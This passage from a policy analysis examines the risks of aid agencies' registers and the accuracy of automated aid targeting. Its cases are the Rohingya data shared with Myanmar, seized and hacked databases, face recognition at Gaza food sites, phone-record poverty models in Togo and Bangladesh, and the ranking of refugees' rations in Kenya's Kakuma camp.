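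If the fingerprint centres do better only when they also have extra monitoring, WFP should hire the monitors first. If fingerprints help without extra monitoring, and few hungry people lose their rations because of them, WFP's case against the Houthis was stronger than the evidence so far suggests. But authorities that profit from theft are unlikely to host such a trial, so even a clear result might not apply to the places where the most food goes missing.

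## Can data collected for aid be kept from parties that would misuse it?

Researchers could use such a trial to measure how much theft fingerprint scans prevent, but they could not measure one of the main harms, because an army may get hold of the register years after the trial ends.

Agencies normally promise purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for another. The father in the school building gave his name to get flour, so the ministry should not be able to use it to look for deserters. But the agency can lose control of the name in four ways. It may agree to share its register with a government, which then finds another use for it. A government or armed group may force the agency to hand the register over, or seize the computers. Hackers may copy the register. And a party to the conflict may have the data from the start because it built or hosts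 the aid system.

Misusing a register rarely takes AI, except when someone uses its photographs to pick a face out of a crowd.

### The Rohingya register

Bangladesh registered the Rohingya refugees on its own in 2017. It signed a data-sharing agreement with UNHCR in January 2018, and the two began a joint registration that June. Staff recorded each family's members, place of origin and relatives abroad, and took photographs, fingerprints and iris scans. UNHCR passed much of this to the government. Refugees over 12 received a "Smart Card", which they needed for food, health care and other services.

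Bangladesh also wanted the data for the checks on refugees that it had agreed with Myanmar, in November 2017, to carry out before any return. Between 2018 and 2021 it sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names with biometric and other data, and Myanmar reportedly agreed to take back about 42,000 people, or 5%. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it did not help draw up the lists, but that the lists sent from 2019 onwards used data from the joint registration, including images of thumbprints.

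Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees between September 2020 and March 2021. All but one said that staff had told them to register for the card and had not mentioned sharing data with Myanmar. One man looked at his receipt after leaving the centre and found that someone had ticked "yes" to sharing, although nobody had asked him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. The one refugee who remembered being asked said he felt unable to refuse because he needed the card.

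UNHCR replied in June 2021 that staff had counselled families in their own language, then asked each family a separate, explicit question about sharing its data with Myanmar. It said staff had confirmed each answer at least twice before anyone signed, and that families who refused got the same card and aid. The refugees interviewed did not remember being given a form to sign.

Twenty-four interviews can't establish how often staff failed to ask the 830,000 refugees for consent, especially as 21 of the interviews were with people whom Myanmar had cleared for return. But other evidence supports the refugees' account. In November 2018, while some refugees were protesting about this risk, a UNHCR official told Reuters that the registration was "not linked to repatriation". UNHCR says Reuters quoted the official selectively, but it accepted that a fuller explanation might have helped in some cases.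 It said the vast majority had consented but did not say how many refused. If almost nobody was recorded as refusing during the protests, staff probably did not ask the question clearly.

UNHCR's best defence is that the register protects the refugees' right to go home. Myanmar denies most Rohingya citizenship and few have papers, so a record of a family's village may be the only proof that the family came from there. That is a good reason to record the village, but a much weaker one for letting the records of people who have not asked to return go to the government they fled. Under UNHCR's own guidelines, it should not share individual case information with a refugee's country of origin. Bangladesh shared the records, but UNHCR knew that it would, and had carried out only smaller risk assessments instead of the full data protection assessment its policy requires.

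The 21 refugees whom Myanmar had cleared all left their shelters and hid in other camps. One said that security forces had threatened to bulldoze his family's hut. Another had heard that he was on a Myanmar list of suspected militants, and feared that his clearance was a trap. An aid worker saw camp leaders try and fail to force the first cleared families onto buses in November 2018. UNHCR said its monitoring had found no harm to anyone. That seems wrong, because a family that abandons its home for fear of deportation has been harmed. But UNHCR's data did not cause all of this harm. Only 12 of the 21 were on the 2019 lists, and the buses came before any list included UNHCR's data.

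The lists were still in use in April 2025, when Bangladesh's interim government announced that Myanmar had confirmed 180,000 of the roughly 800,000 people on them as eligible to return. By then the Arakan Army, a rebel group, had captured much of the area the refugees came from, so Myanmar's government no longer controlled many of their villages. No public inquiry appears to have settled whether staff asked the question about Myanmar, and no public evidence appears to link the lists to an arrest or an attack.

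The transfer probably contributed to a later harm, because the families who lost their rations in 2025 for refusing new scans feared another transfer. They had asked for a written guarantee, although one like Lebanon's would have been hard to enforce.

### Seizure and coercion

In the best-known seizure of personal data, the Taliban gained control of databases that foreign donors had helped the Afghan government build, including the national identity register and the payroll of the army and police, when they took Kabul in August 2021. They also captured some of the American military's handheld scanners. In 2022 a German researcher bought a used scanner of this kind online and found the names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people on it.

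Human Rights Watch investigated that year and concluded that the Taliban might have used the captured data against opponents in some cases. A former military commander said the Taliban had scanned his fingerprints and irises while they held him. His account suggests that they were checking or collecting biometrics, but it doesn't show which database they used.

All of these were state or military records. There appears to be no public evidence that the Taliban captured an aid agency's register and used it to find somebody. Afghanistan is good evidence that the winner of a war takes over the loser's databases, but only indirect evidence about aid. The Houthis' seizure of computers from UN offices in Yemen is closer to direct evidence, although nobody has said publicly what was on them.

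A government that controls aid groups' access can demand their data without raiding their offices. In March 2025 Israel began requiring international aid groups that work with Palestinians to list every employee involved in managing or carrying out their programmes. The list must include names, contact details, and passport or Palestinian identity numbers, according to the judgment of Israel's High Court of Justice in *AIDA The Association of International Development Agencies N’ Inter-Ministerial Team* (2026). The requirement covers staff, not aid recipients, though some Palestinian staff probably need aid too.

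On 30 December 2025 Israel told groups including the medical charity MSF, Oxfam and the Norwegian Refugee Council that their registrations had expired. They had 60 days to supply the lists or stop work in Gaza and the West Bank (Al Arabiya's *Israel says top court upholds aid groups Gaza ban* (2026)). Human Rights Watch's *Aid groups barred from Gaza, West Bank* (2026) counted 37 groups that faced a ban for refusing. After months of talks, MSF decided not to share its list. The High Court froze the ban in February 2026, but on 19 May it rejected the groups' case and gave them 30 days to comply.

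The groups argued that the demand violated their neutrality and exposed staff to retaliation. They also said it would make them break European data protection law, because the EU's decision to trust Israel's privacy rules does not cover the occupied territories (Norwegian Refugee Council's *Humanitarian organisations petition Israeli High Court as closure deadline approaches*). Israel's High Court of Justice replied that the data would go to government computers inside Israel, where the EU's decision applies, and that European law could not bind Israel. It pointed out that at least 41 organisations, 14 of them from the EU, had already supplied some or all of the information.

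The court's strongest argument was about security. The groups already check job applicants against public sanctions lists, but a secret member of Hamas will not be on one, and an intelligence service may know who he is. The court also stressed that Israel was asking only for basic details, but an official can use an identity number to look up the person's address and relatives in other files. The Israeli privacy rules that the court relied on also exempt uses that are necessary and proportionate for national security. The staff fear those uses, so purpose limitation gives them little protection here.

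Supplying a list does not guarantee registration. By March 2026 Israel had received 129 applications and approved 30 (JNS's *High Court rejects challenge to Israel’s aid organization vetting system*). In July another panel of the High Court urged Save the Children and other groups to withdraw petitions against refusals. Save the Children had been refused partly over public statements that the state regarded as "delegitimizing" Israel (The Jerusalem Post's *High Court urges international aid groups to withdraw registration petitions*). That reason makes the groups' fear of political screening more plausible.

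The clearest harm to recipients so far is that fewer agencies can reach them. An Israeli aid expert has since said that only eight to ten organisations are allowed to bring supplies into Gaza, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Board of Peace faults Israel, Hamas over Gaza tents, aid*. The registration dispute is presumably one reason.

Aid groups also voluntarily give armies some data, such as clinic locations, so that soldiers will not fire on the clinics. On 27 November 2026 an Israeli strike killed two MSF staff outside a clinic whose location MSF had given to the army. Israel called the two "terrorists posing as humanitarian workers" (Reuters' *Israeli strike killed two staff outside Gaza clinic, MSF says* (2026)). Sharing the location did not protect the staff, but the strike doesn't establish that the army used the location to find them.

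### The intrusion at the ICRC

On 19 January 2022 the ICRC disclosed that hackers had broken into servers holding data on more than 515,000 people, including missing persons, detainees and children travelling alone. At least 60 Red Cross and Red Crescent societies had supplied the data, which they use to reunite families separated by war, disaster, migration or detention.

The ICRC published a fuller account that February. The hackers had used a known flaw in a password management program. A fix was available, but the ICRC had not installed it in time. The hackers got in on 9 November 2021, and a security company noticed them 70 days later. Part of their code would run only on the ICRC's own servers, so they had evidently targeted the ICRC deliberately.

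The ICRC did not say who the hackers were. It had to presume that they had copied the data, but it had received no ransom demand and found no sign that anyone had published or sold the files. This makes it less likely that criminals took the data to sell, but a government looking for an exile's relatives would keep quiet about having it.

The proven harm was disruption, because the ICRC had to take the systems offline while the Red Cross movement was reuniting an average of 12 missing people a day with their families. Nobody has shown publicly that the hackers used a record against the person in it.

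An agency can usually reduce the risk of misuse by collecting less data. It doesn't need names to count sacks of flour, for example. But to find a missing boy, it has to record who he is and where his mother last saw him, and then protect that dangerous information. Even the ICRC, which has unusually strong reasons to take confidentiality seriously, was late installing a software update before it was hacked. The more recent cyberattack on WFP has raised similar fears for people in Gaza.

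### Face recognition at food sites in Gaza

In May 2025 Israel planned to replace most of the UN's food distribution in Gaza with a few guarded centres, and to require face recognition of people who came for food. A UNICEF spokesman said the plan contravened "basic humanitarian principles" (Biometric Update's *Israel seeks funding for plan to require facial recognition*). The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation (GHF), the American organisation that ran the centres with Israeli and US backing, had promised "no eligibility requirements" (Global Voices' *A new aid regime for Gaza*, 2025). If anyone could collect food, GHF had no need to identify people, except perhaps to stop them collecting twice.

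The most detailed account comes from two contractors who worked at the sites and spoke anonymously to the Associated Press for *U.S. contractors say their colleagues are firing live ammo* (2025). Both said American analysts and Israeli soldiers watched live video of the distributions together in a control room. One said some cameras had face-recognition software that showed the name and age of any "person of interest" already in the system. He said staff had orders to photograph anyone who looked "out of place", and that these photos also went into the database. He did not know where the rest of its data came from, and the AP could not verify his account.

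Documents support part of this claim. The Associated Press saw an internal report by Safe Reach Solutions, the company that ran the sites for the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation (GHF). The report described a card with photographs of "persons of interest" taken at the sites. The AP also saw video feeds labelled "analytics", but software that only counts people in a crowd could have the same label.

Safe Reach Solutions said that it did not gather intelligence and had never used biometrics. The photo card is hard to reconcile with the first denial, unless the company considers it ordinary site security. It doesn't contradict the second, since a guard can compare a face with a photograph by eye. An Israeli security official said that the army had not developed or operated any screening systems within the sites. This does not rule out an American system whose images soldiers watched from elsewhere.

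Other reports have weaker evidence. *Revealed* (Blau and Czerny, 2025), which relies partly on one unnamed source, describes Safe Reach Solutions recruiting former intelligence staff to analyse satellite, drone and camera images. Middle East Eye's *US contractors at Gaza aid centre interrogated source of journalist* alleges that contractors questioned a man about one of the outlet's reporters. An Israeli strike later killed the reporter. GHF called the claim "absurd and completely false". Even if the questioning took place, its timing does not prove that it led to the strike.

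In August 2025 GHF also began a trial in which people could reserve a food parcel online by giving personal details and photo identification. The reservation system needed only a fixed rule. GHF said that the trial would help people who lose out when food goes to whoever arrives first. That is a fair point, because frail people can't outrun young men. But a family that withheld its details because it distrusted GHF would still have had to compete for food.

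Gunfire was the proven danger at the aid sites, whatever the cameras there recorded. Gaza's health ministry and witnesses said several hundred people had died on the roads to the sites by early July 2025. The Israeli army said it fired only warning shots and was investigating reports of harm to civilians.

### Palantir at the coordination centre

GHF operated for about four and a half months. Its former headquarters in southern Israel now houses the Civil-Military Coordination Center, which the US military set up in October 2025 to monitor the ceasefire and help get aid into Gaza. By December the centre had helped move more than 30,000 truckloads of aid and commercial goods, according to CENTCOM's *CMCC Achieves Gaza Support Milestone, Welcomes More Partners* (2025).

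Documentary evidence indicates that Palantir works there. Responsible Statecraft's *In new peace, US firms will help Israel spy on and target*, first published by +972 Magazine, cites a seating chart with a place for a representative of Maven, the battlefield system Palantir built for the US military. A US Army photograph shows soldiers in front of a monitor running Palantir software.

Three unnamed diplomatic sources are the basis for the claim that Palantir tracks the aid itself. They told Drop Site News for *Palantir's AI Is Already Playing a Major Role in Tracking Gaza Aid* (2026) that the company had a permanent desk at the centre and that its representative fed data on convoys and distributions into Palantir's systems. Palantir did not respond to either outlet. In August, Intelligence Online's *Barbaricum, les petites mains de Palantir pour épauler le renseignement sur Gaza* (2026)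 reported that Palantir also supplies the platform for a joint American-Israeli military intelligence centre in the same town, Kiryat Gat.

Nobody has shown that data on aid reach the people who choose targets. Drop Site News argues that the data could "in theory" reach them, because Palantir designs its civilian and military products to exchange data, but it does not know which products track the aid. Its sources also do not say that the system holds recipients' names. Israel already controls what enters Gaza, so tracking would mostly add information about where the food goes afterwards, which could still reveal where people are sheltering.

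Records of individuals would also be useful for some plans. According to Responsible Statecraft, Israel wanted its internal security agency to approve everyone who moved into proposed housing compounds for about 25,000 people each, and to exclude people with ties to Hamas. Because Hamas has governed Gaza since 2007, those ties could include a job at a public hospital. The World Peace Foundation's *RIP GHF?* places the screening of individual recipients in a longer history of counter-terrorism rules on aid. Donors' demands for sanctions checks are part of that history, although donors who check names usually don't have soldiers controlling who gets in.

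### Can data collection be a method of warfare?

Southey argues in *The Cost of Aid* that data collected for aid can be kept from parties that would misuse them. Agencies have long collected data to manage queues and remove duplicates, and Southey does not object to that. But Southey argues that the legal position changes when the data take on a security role. The tests are whether the purpose goes beyond fair distribution, whether armed actors can see the data, and whether people become more likely to be detained or attacked as a result.

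Warring parties must let impartial relief through and may not starve civilians as a method of warfare. By this argument, a party that makes food conditional on an opaque biometric scan may be obstructing relief arbitrarily. If the scan predictably keeps hungry people away, the party also risks breaching the ban on starvation.

Before attacking, an army must do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and must treat people as civilians if in doubt. If a camera at a food site wrongly matched the father to a wanted man, an army that attacked him on the basis of the match would probably breach that duty. As with sanctions lists, most matches are likely to be wrong when few of the people in the queue are wanted.

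A donor state that knew about the practice and contributed materially to it might then be responsible for assisting a violation. Contractors who used the data for targeting might count as taking a direct part in the fighting and so lose their protection from attack. Southey also wants states to review such software as they would a new weapon, under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. But neither Israel nor the United States has joined that treaty.

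One reply is that gathering intelligence is legal in war, and an army may look for enemy fighters wherever they are. States may also supervise relief. Israel's High Court of Justice relied on the Fourth Geneva Convention, which lets a state refuse passage to goods if it has serious reasons to fear they will be diverted, and held that checking aid workers protects neutrality. That reasoning covers supplies and the people who deliver them, but it does not clearly extend to the people who receive them.

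The targeting part of the argument applies only if the data reach an army's target lists, which nobody has established. The part about relief is stronger, because a mother who stays away from a food site for fear of its camera goes hungry even if the camera is switched off. A court would still have to decide whether the party running the site meant to deprive people like her of food or was merely indifferent. No one seems to have measured how many people in Gaza stayed away for this reason, but the Rohingya families gave up food over a scan even though no warring party ran it.

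### Possible harm and proven harm

Agencies can fairly reply that much of this is speculation. There appears to be no public proof that anyone has used an aid agency's register of recipients to find and kill a person on it. The proven cases of lethal misuse involve state records. In Rwanda in 1994, militias at roadblocks used identity cards that stated each person's ethnic group to choose whom to kill. The documented harms from aid data are families in hiding, lost rations and a tracing service that had to shut down. Hunger, by contrast, is certain, and registration also helps agencies find lost relatives and people with special needs.

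But misuse would be hard to detect. Police who arrest someone at a checkpoint do not tell them which file their name came from, and an agency seldom learns what happened to refugees after they went home. Even finding out what staff had said at a registration desk took Human Rights Watch about seven months of interviews with refugees and others.

Where journalists have good sources, the lack of proof that aid data has been misused is some evidence that it hasn't been. Journalists have uncovered Lavender, a machine-learning system that reportedly marked 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants for the Israeli army. Yet even Southey, who discusses Lavender, treats the use of aid data in such systems only as a possibility. If Lavender had relied heavily on aid registers, someone might well have said so. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence in northern Yemen, where the Houthis detain UN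 staff.

An agency therefore has to weigh a risk that it can't measure. Suppose its register covers 100,000 people, an army is hunting 200 of them, and there is a 5% chance that the army will get the register. The army would find 20 of the 200 if the register held only names, and 40 if it also held fingerprints and photographs, because some of them registered under false names. Adding biometrics would then lead to one more person being caught on average (0.05 × 20). If the biometrics also recover 5% of the rations, the agency can feed another 5,000 people every month.

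Many people would accept that exchange, but whether it is worthwhile depends heavily on the place and on the alternative. If the army is about to capture the town and the chance is 50%, the expected number of people caught rises to ten. If ration cards and surprise inspections would recover 4% of the food, the scans feed only 1,000 more people. The agency also can't defend the choice just by adding up the totals, because the person who is caught is not one of those who gain a meal.

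## Is automated targeting accurate enough to cut people off?

Even if a family's data never leave the agency, the family can lose its food aid because a model scores it as better off than it is. When funding falls, agencies rely more on such scores to decide whom to drop. But most published tests of these models come from programmes that were giving people extra money, where a family left out by mistake was no worse off than before.

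### How Togo ranked people by their phone records

The best-documented case is Novissi, a programme launched by Togo's government in April 2020 that paid people roughly $20 a month through their phones. At first it used a fixed rule, paying people around the capital whose occupation in the voter register marked them as informal workers. Later that year the government and the charity GiveDirectly wanted to reach the rural poor, but Togo had no register of household incomes. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers ranked people by poverty without one.

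The researchers first used wealth estimates, which a machine-learning model had derived from satellite images, to find the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest districts. In September 2020 interviewers surveyed 8,915 phone users who seemed to live in those cantons. A proxy means test turned each person's answers into an estimate of living standards. The researchers then trained a machine-learning model to predict these estimates from phone companies' records of each person's phone use alone, so that it could score subscribers who had not been interviewed. The programme had enough money for 29% of people in the area, so it set the cut-off there and paid those with the lowest scores.

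The table gives the share of the poorest 29% whom each method would have missed. The national column comes from a simulation of a countrywide programme, using an earlier household survey.

| Method | Rural programme | National simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning on phone records | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (large districts) first | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons first | 67% | 52% |
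| People who spend least on their phones | 68% | 60% |
| Proxy means test | not available | 37% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |

The phone model was clearly better than the geographic methods the government was considering for the rural programme, but nationally it was only slightly better than choosing the poorest cantons. Nowak compares the phone model's 53% with the proxy means test's 37%, but those figures come from different columns, and the fair comparison is 50% with 37%. Achieving the 37% would also require a freshly calibrated test and a register of every household, which Togo did not have.

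The 53% figure is uncertain. The phone survey could not measure what people consumed, so the researchers used a proxy means test to classify people as poor, and that test explained only about 48% of the variation in consumption. The figure therefore measures how often two estimates of poverty disagreed.

The model and phone records also had to be recent. In tests with a model or phone records about 18 months out of date, the share of selected people who were poor fell by 10–14%, which removed most of the advantage over geographic targeting. An agency that trains a model once and keeps using it may soon do no better than if it had chosen recipients by district.

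Many poor people never reached the model. In rural areas, 71% of men owned a phone but only 33% of women. About 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. If these hurdles were independent of each other and of the model's errors, only about 14% of the people poor enough to qualify would have been paid (0.40 × 0.72 × 0.47). Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not systematically rank women as richer than they were, but it could not score women who had no phone.

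Even so, Novissi was probably a good use of the method. The government needed to act within weeks, and its realistic alternatives missed more of the poor. The researchers also simulated dividing a $4 million budget equally among 154,238 registrants, which would have given each about $26. Assuming a dollar is worth more to a poorer person, every targeting method they tried could do more good than that if the programme chose the right number of recipients. This is some of the best evidence for ranking people, though the payments were extra cash, not anyone's only source of food.

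### Villages in Bangladesh and the cost of asking

Later work compared phone records with the methods agencies already use. In 2023 GiveDirectly paid about $300 each to 22,000 households in Cox's Bazar, the Bangladeshi district that hosts the Rohingya camps. The recipients were local villagers, not refugees. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the consumption of 5,006 households there and checked how well each method would have found the poorest 21%.

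A proxy means test missed 48% of those it was meant to identify. A machine-learning model that used 1,578 statistics about each phone missed 68%, and residents meeting in groups of 12 to 25 missed 74%. A lottery would have missed 79%.

The proxy means test was tested under ideal conditions, because the researchers used machine learning to choose its weights and tried it on households from the same survey. The meetings in Bangladesh did much worse than those in the Indonesian experiment, where residents almost matched the formula. Residents in Bangladesh were asked for the households with the lowest "socio-economic status", not the lowest consumption, and they were more likely to choose widows and widowers. But the meetings did no better than the phone model at finding people who considered themselves poor, so a different idea of poverty doesn't explain most of the gap.

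A cheap method can still do more good than an accurate one if the budget is small. Suppose a programme has to screen 100,000 households, and it costs $4 to interview each one or 50 cents to score it from phone records. Suppose also that 52% of the aid reaches the poorest households with interviews, and 32% with phone scoring. With a budget of $5 million, interviews leave $4.6 million for aid, and the poorest get about $2.4 million, compared with $1.6 million under phone scoring. With a budget of $500,000, interviews leave $100,000 for aid, and the poorest get $52,000. Phone scoring leaves $450,000, and the poorest get $144,000.

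Aiken and colleagues combined their results with data on programmes around the world and estimate that phone records would be the best targeting method for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes. Programmes in refugee camps are unlikely to be among them, because the agency has already registered everyone in the camp and an interview costs far less than a year's food for a family.

Targeting without machine learning also produces errors on this scale. Nowak cites a review of 42 poverty-targeted schemes in 25 countries, none of which had an exclusion error below 44%. Gonzales Martinez and Cooray (2025) report much lower errors in *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning*, where adding information about neighbouring districts cut a model's exclusion error in Indonesia from 28% to 20%. But they were looking for the poorest 40%, and a lottery would miss only 60%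 of that group. They also tested the model on survey data, which doesn't account for people who miss out because they never hear about the programme or can't register. And information about districts can't distinguish between families who live in the same camp.

### Poor, hungry or likely to benefit?

A model that is good at finding poor households can still be bad at finding hungry ones. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) tested models based on phone data in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. It measured accuracy by the correlation between predicted and actual values, where 0 means the predictions are useless and 1 means they are perfect. Across the four countries, the correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 for household assets, but only from 0.04 to 0.17 for food security. Even the best food security predictions accounted for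 only about 3% of the variation (0.17²).

Phone habits seem to reflect wealth that a family has built up over years, which is a serious problem for an agency distributing food, because a family's food can run out in a week. Proxy means tests have a similar weakness. Gonzales Martinez and Cooray cite research from Niger in which a proxy means test was better at finding households that were always poor, while another method, based on how households get their food and income, was better at finding those temporarily short of food.

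The phone models also did worse when the people they ranked were alike. In Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, the correlation for assets was 0.44 to 0.60 nationally but only 0.32 to 0.37 among rural people, because much of what the models had learned was how to tell urban from rural. The paper on Novissi found that the phone model outperformed geographic targeting most in uniform areas. Both findings can be true, because geographic targeting is even worse at telling neighbours apart. People in a refugee camp live in one place under the same restrictions, so they are probably among the hardest to rank.

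An agency that could measure hunger perfectly would still not know who gains most from aid. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2025) uses data from five randomised trials to compare helping the worst off with helping those who would gain most. The trials covered grants to very poor families in India, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. In most of the trials, worse-off people gained more on average, but gains varied greatly among people who were equally badly off.

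When the model could estimate each person's gain accurately, selecting by gain did much better, usually even for a decision-maker who gave extra weight to the worst off. But Sharma and Wilder achieved that accuracy by giving the model part of the outcome data in advance, which no agency can do. In most of the trials, the data available beforehand were not good enough to estimate gain that accurately. An agency that claims to select by impact should therefore have to show that it can predict impact.

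The two goals probably conflict less for food rations than for job training, because a meal does most for someone who would otherwise not have eaten. They can still conflict, since a toddler on the edge of severe malnutrition may gain more from the same rice than an equally hungry adult. That is a reason to give the child extra food, and doing so doesn't require a model of anyone's wealth.

### Four categories in Kakuma

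Refugees in Kenya's camps lost food because of a ranking. About 300,000 refugees live in and around Kakuma, in the dry north-west, and until August 2025 everyone in the camp received the same ration. WFP measures rations against a minimum food basket, which costs about $20 and is meant to cover one person's basic needs for a month.

According to WFP's *Kenya Annual Country Report 2025*, refugee rations in Kenya were already falling, from 60% of the food basket in January to 32% in June and July, the lowest in the operation's history. WFP also suspended cash payments. In May, a UN report carried by Global Issues' *Kenya* (2025) had warned that rations could fall to 28%.

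In August, Kenya's refugee department, WFP and UNHCR introduced the four categories under the name "differentiated assistance". Category 1 was for the most vulnerable. The development magazine D+C reports that it covers about 29% of households in Kakuma, including households with many dependants and those headed by children, elderly people or disabled people. Category 2 households had a limited ability to meet their needs, Category 3 households were supposed to be partly self-reliant, and Category 4 households were supposed to be fully self-reliant.

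WFP says the categories reflect each household's "socio-economic status and capacities". The public descriptions list types of household, which suggests a fixed rule, and none of them mentions phone records or machine learning. But they do not explain how the agencies combined the traits or where they set the cutoffs, so a refugee who wants to contest a category faces the same difficulty as someone scored by an opaque model, even if the rule was simple.

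The data were known to be incomplete. Refugee leaders told MacDonald (2025, *Examining the Link between Aid, Integration, and Support for Refugees*) that many people in Category 3 had refused to take part in the assessment because they feared it was linked to forced Kenyan citizenship. If the agencies put people in Category 3 because they hadn't answered, they treated missing information as a sign of lower need. WFP began a new survey in October to correct such mistakes, and more people reportedly took part.

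Published ration levels differ mainly because they changed so often.

| Date | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 (no categories yet) | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| June and July 2025 (no categories yet) | 32% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| August and September 2025 | 40% | 20% | nothing | nothing |
| Early October 2025 | 55% in food, plus $2.65 | 35% in food, plus $2.55 | $3.55 | nothing |
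| December 2025 | 60% | 40% | 20% | nothing |
| From early 2026 | 80% | 60% | 20% | nothing |

The October figures come from MacDonald and apply to Kakuma camp, while the others are WFP's and cover all of Kenya's camps. WFP (2026) dates the last increase from February, but WFP's *Kenya country strategic plan, revision [3]* (2026), issued on 2 April, dates it from April. Both have it lasting until September 2026.

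In August 2025 the food reached 512,887 people, or 69% of the camps' population, according to WFP (2025). The other 31%, around 230,000 people, got nothing.

WFP was also handing out less food in total than in July, so comparing these rations with July's 32% would be misleading. If 29% of people were in Category 1 and 40% in Category 2, sharing the same food equally would have given everyone about 20% of the basket (0.29 × 40 + 0.40 × 20 = 19.6). Compared with equal shares, the ranking left Category 2's ration almost unchanged and doubled Category 1's by giving Categories 3 and 4 nothing.

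### Protests, complaints and sharing

A demonstration in the neighbouring Kalobeyei settlement turned violent on 28 July, shortly before the first distribution under the new system. Police killed at least two people during protests over the change, according to *Why It's a Bad Idea to Triage Refugee Food Aid*, an allAfrica article by researchers Madison Bakewell, Vittorio Bruni and Olivier Sterck. WFP had to suspend distributions temporarily, and blamed misinformation, political interference and uncertainty about the cuts. The protests had stopped by October, but refugee leaders attributed this largely to the armed police at food distributions, so the end of the protests is poor evidence that people had accepted the system.

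Refugees made more than 12,000 complaints about their categories. If the 720,000 people who had been receiving food lived in households of five, that is about one complaint for every 12 households. A complaint does not prove a mistake, and some wrongly classified people may not have complained. But the agencies did move some households into more vulnerable categories, and WFP planned an extra distribution for them in September.

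Bakewell, Bruni and Sterck found nobody in any category who supported the system. A single mother of two told them, "Let everyone get the same, even if it's just a spoonful." Another single mother had young children, no job and no support, but had been put in Category 3 when single mothers were supposed to be in Category 1. MacDonald's *Wave 2 Report* (2026), based on interviews in July 2025, records similar complaints about orphans in Categories 3 and 4 and business owners in Category 1.

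These interviews don't show how common the mistakes were. MacDonald spoke to only 18 refugee leaders, and people with a grievance may be keener to talk to researchers. The strongest numerical evidence is WFP's report that 82% of refugee households depended entirely on aid in 2025. If that was also true in August, when 31% of people got nothing, then at least 13% of refugees were both fully dependent and cut off (82 + 31 − 100). This is only a rough minimum, because one figure counts households and the other counts people, and they may come from different months. Still, it strongly suggests that the ranking excluded some people who couldn't cope.

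The cut may also have made the categories outdated. One shopkeeper told the researchers that refugees had bought about 90% of his goods with WFP's cash payments. A survey before the cut would have recorded him as a business owner, but he had to close once his customers lost their payments. An agency can't assume that people's other income will survive an aid cut in a camp where most trade depends on aid.

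Neighbours in Categories 1 and 2 made up for some of the errors by sharing food and cash with families in Categories 3 and 4, which MacDonald credits with preventing immediate starvation. But households had little left to give, and some feared that giving would reveal their category. Refugees also sold the iron sheets from their roofs, and many, mostly from Categories 3 and 4, left for South Sudan. Bakewell, Bruni and Sterck argue that cutting off food where nobody can earn a living may amount to forcing refugees back to danger, which refugee law forbids.

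At the end of September, new donations allowed WFP to restore a small cash payment to Category 3. Leaders reported more hope in the camp and fewer departures, so the payment probably helped. Category 4 still got nothing.

Early in 2026, 429,500 refugees in Kenya's camps, or 60%, still faced crisis levels of hunger or worse, including 186,500 in the more severe emergency phase. The median amount of aid refugees received in Kakuma had fallen by 53%, according to a World Bank study reported in The Star's *World Bank raises alarm over aid cuts to refugees* (2026). WFP had used the extra money to raise rations in Categories 1 and 2 but kept Category 3 at 20%. In April it fed 547,368 refugees at the higher rations, about 57,000 fewer than in December.

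### Equal shares or a ranking?

WFP's case for ranking is understandable. Nobody has enough at 20% of the basket, and an orphan has fewer ways to find the rest than a shopkeeper. Equal shares would ignore that difference in need, which is hard to reconcile with impartiality.

The case for equal shares is that the agency may not be able to tell the orphan's household from the shopkeeper's, and if it mixes them up, it takes food from the orphan. Equal shares also need no survey or appeals office and give people no reason to hide a small income.

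Which side is right depends on how different the households are, how often the ranking is wrong and how much neighbours share. Suppose a camp has 100 families, and the 50 neediest can each get 10% of the food they need without aid. The agency has enough to give every family 30% of the food it needs, or to give 50 families 60% and the others nothing.

Missing 60% of one's food is more than twice as bad as missing 30%, so we measure harm as the square of the missing share, in tens of percentage points. Missing 60% counts as 36 and missing 30% as 9. The table shows the average harm per family, first if the 50 less needy families can find 60% of their own food, and then if they can find only 20%. An error rate of 30% means that 15 of the neediest families get nothing and 15 less needy families get aid in their place.

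| How the agency divides the food | Others find 60% | Others find 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 18.5 | 30.5 |
| Cut-off, no errors | 12.5 | 36.5 |
| Cut-off, 30% errors | 20.9 | 38.3 |
| Cut-off, 30% errors, neighbours share | 17.7 | 32.2 |
| Two tiers, 30% errors | 17.5 | 31.1 |

When families differ a lot in how hungry they are, giving aid only to those a perfect ranking selects does much better than equal shares. That advantage disappears if the ranking misses more than about 21% of the neediest families. A lottery would miss 50% here, so the ranking has to be far better than chance. When families are nearly equally hungry, equal shares do better than even a perfect ranking, because the excluded families are almost as hungry as the selected ones were before the aid.

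In the fourth row, each selected family gives a quarter of its ration to an excluded one. Sharing makes the errors less harmful, and when the families differ a lot, the cut-off could now miss up to about 35% of the neediest and still do as well as equal shares. But the agency would be relying on hungry people to give up food to correct its mistakes.

In the last row, the selected families get 40% and the others 20%, so every family gets something. In both kinds of camp, these tiers do better than a cut-off with the same errors. They also do better than equal shares where families differ, and almost as well where families are alike. An agency that doesn't know how accurate its ranking is would therefore do well to choose a small difference in rations over a large one.

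These results depend on how we count harm. Someone who cared only about the total food eaten would have no preference among most of these plans, and someone who cared mainly about preventing starvation would object even more strongly to leaving a needy family with nothing.

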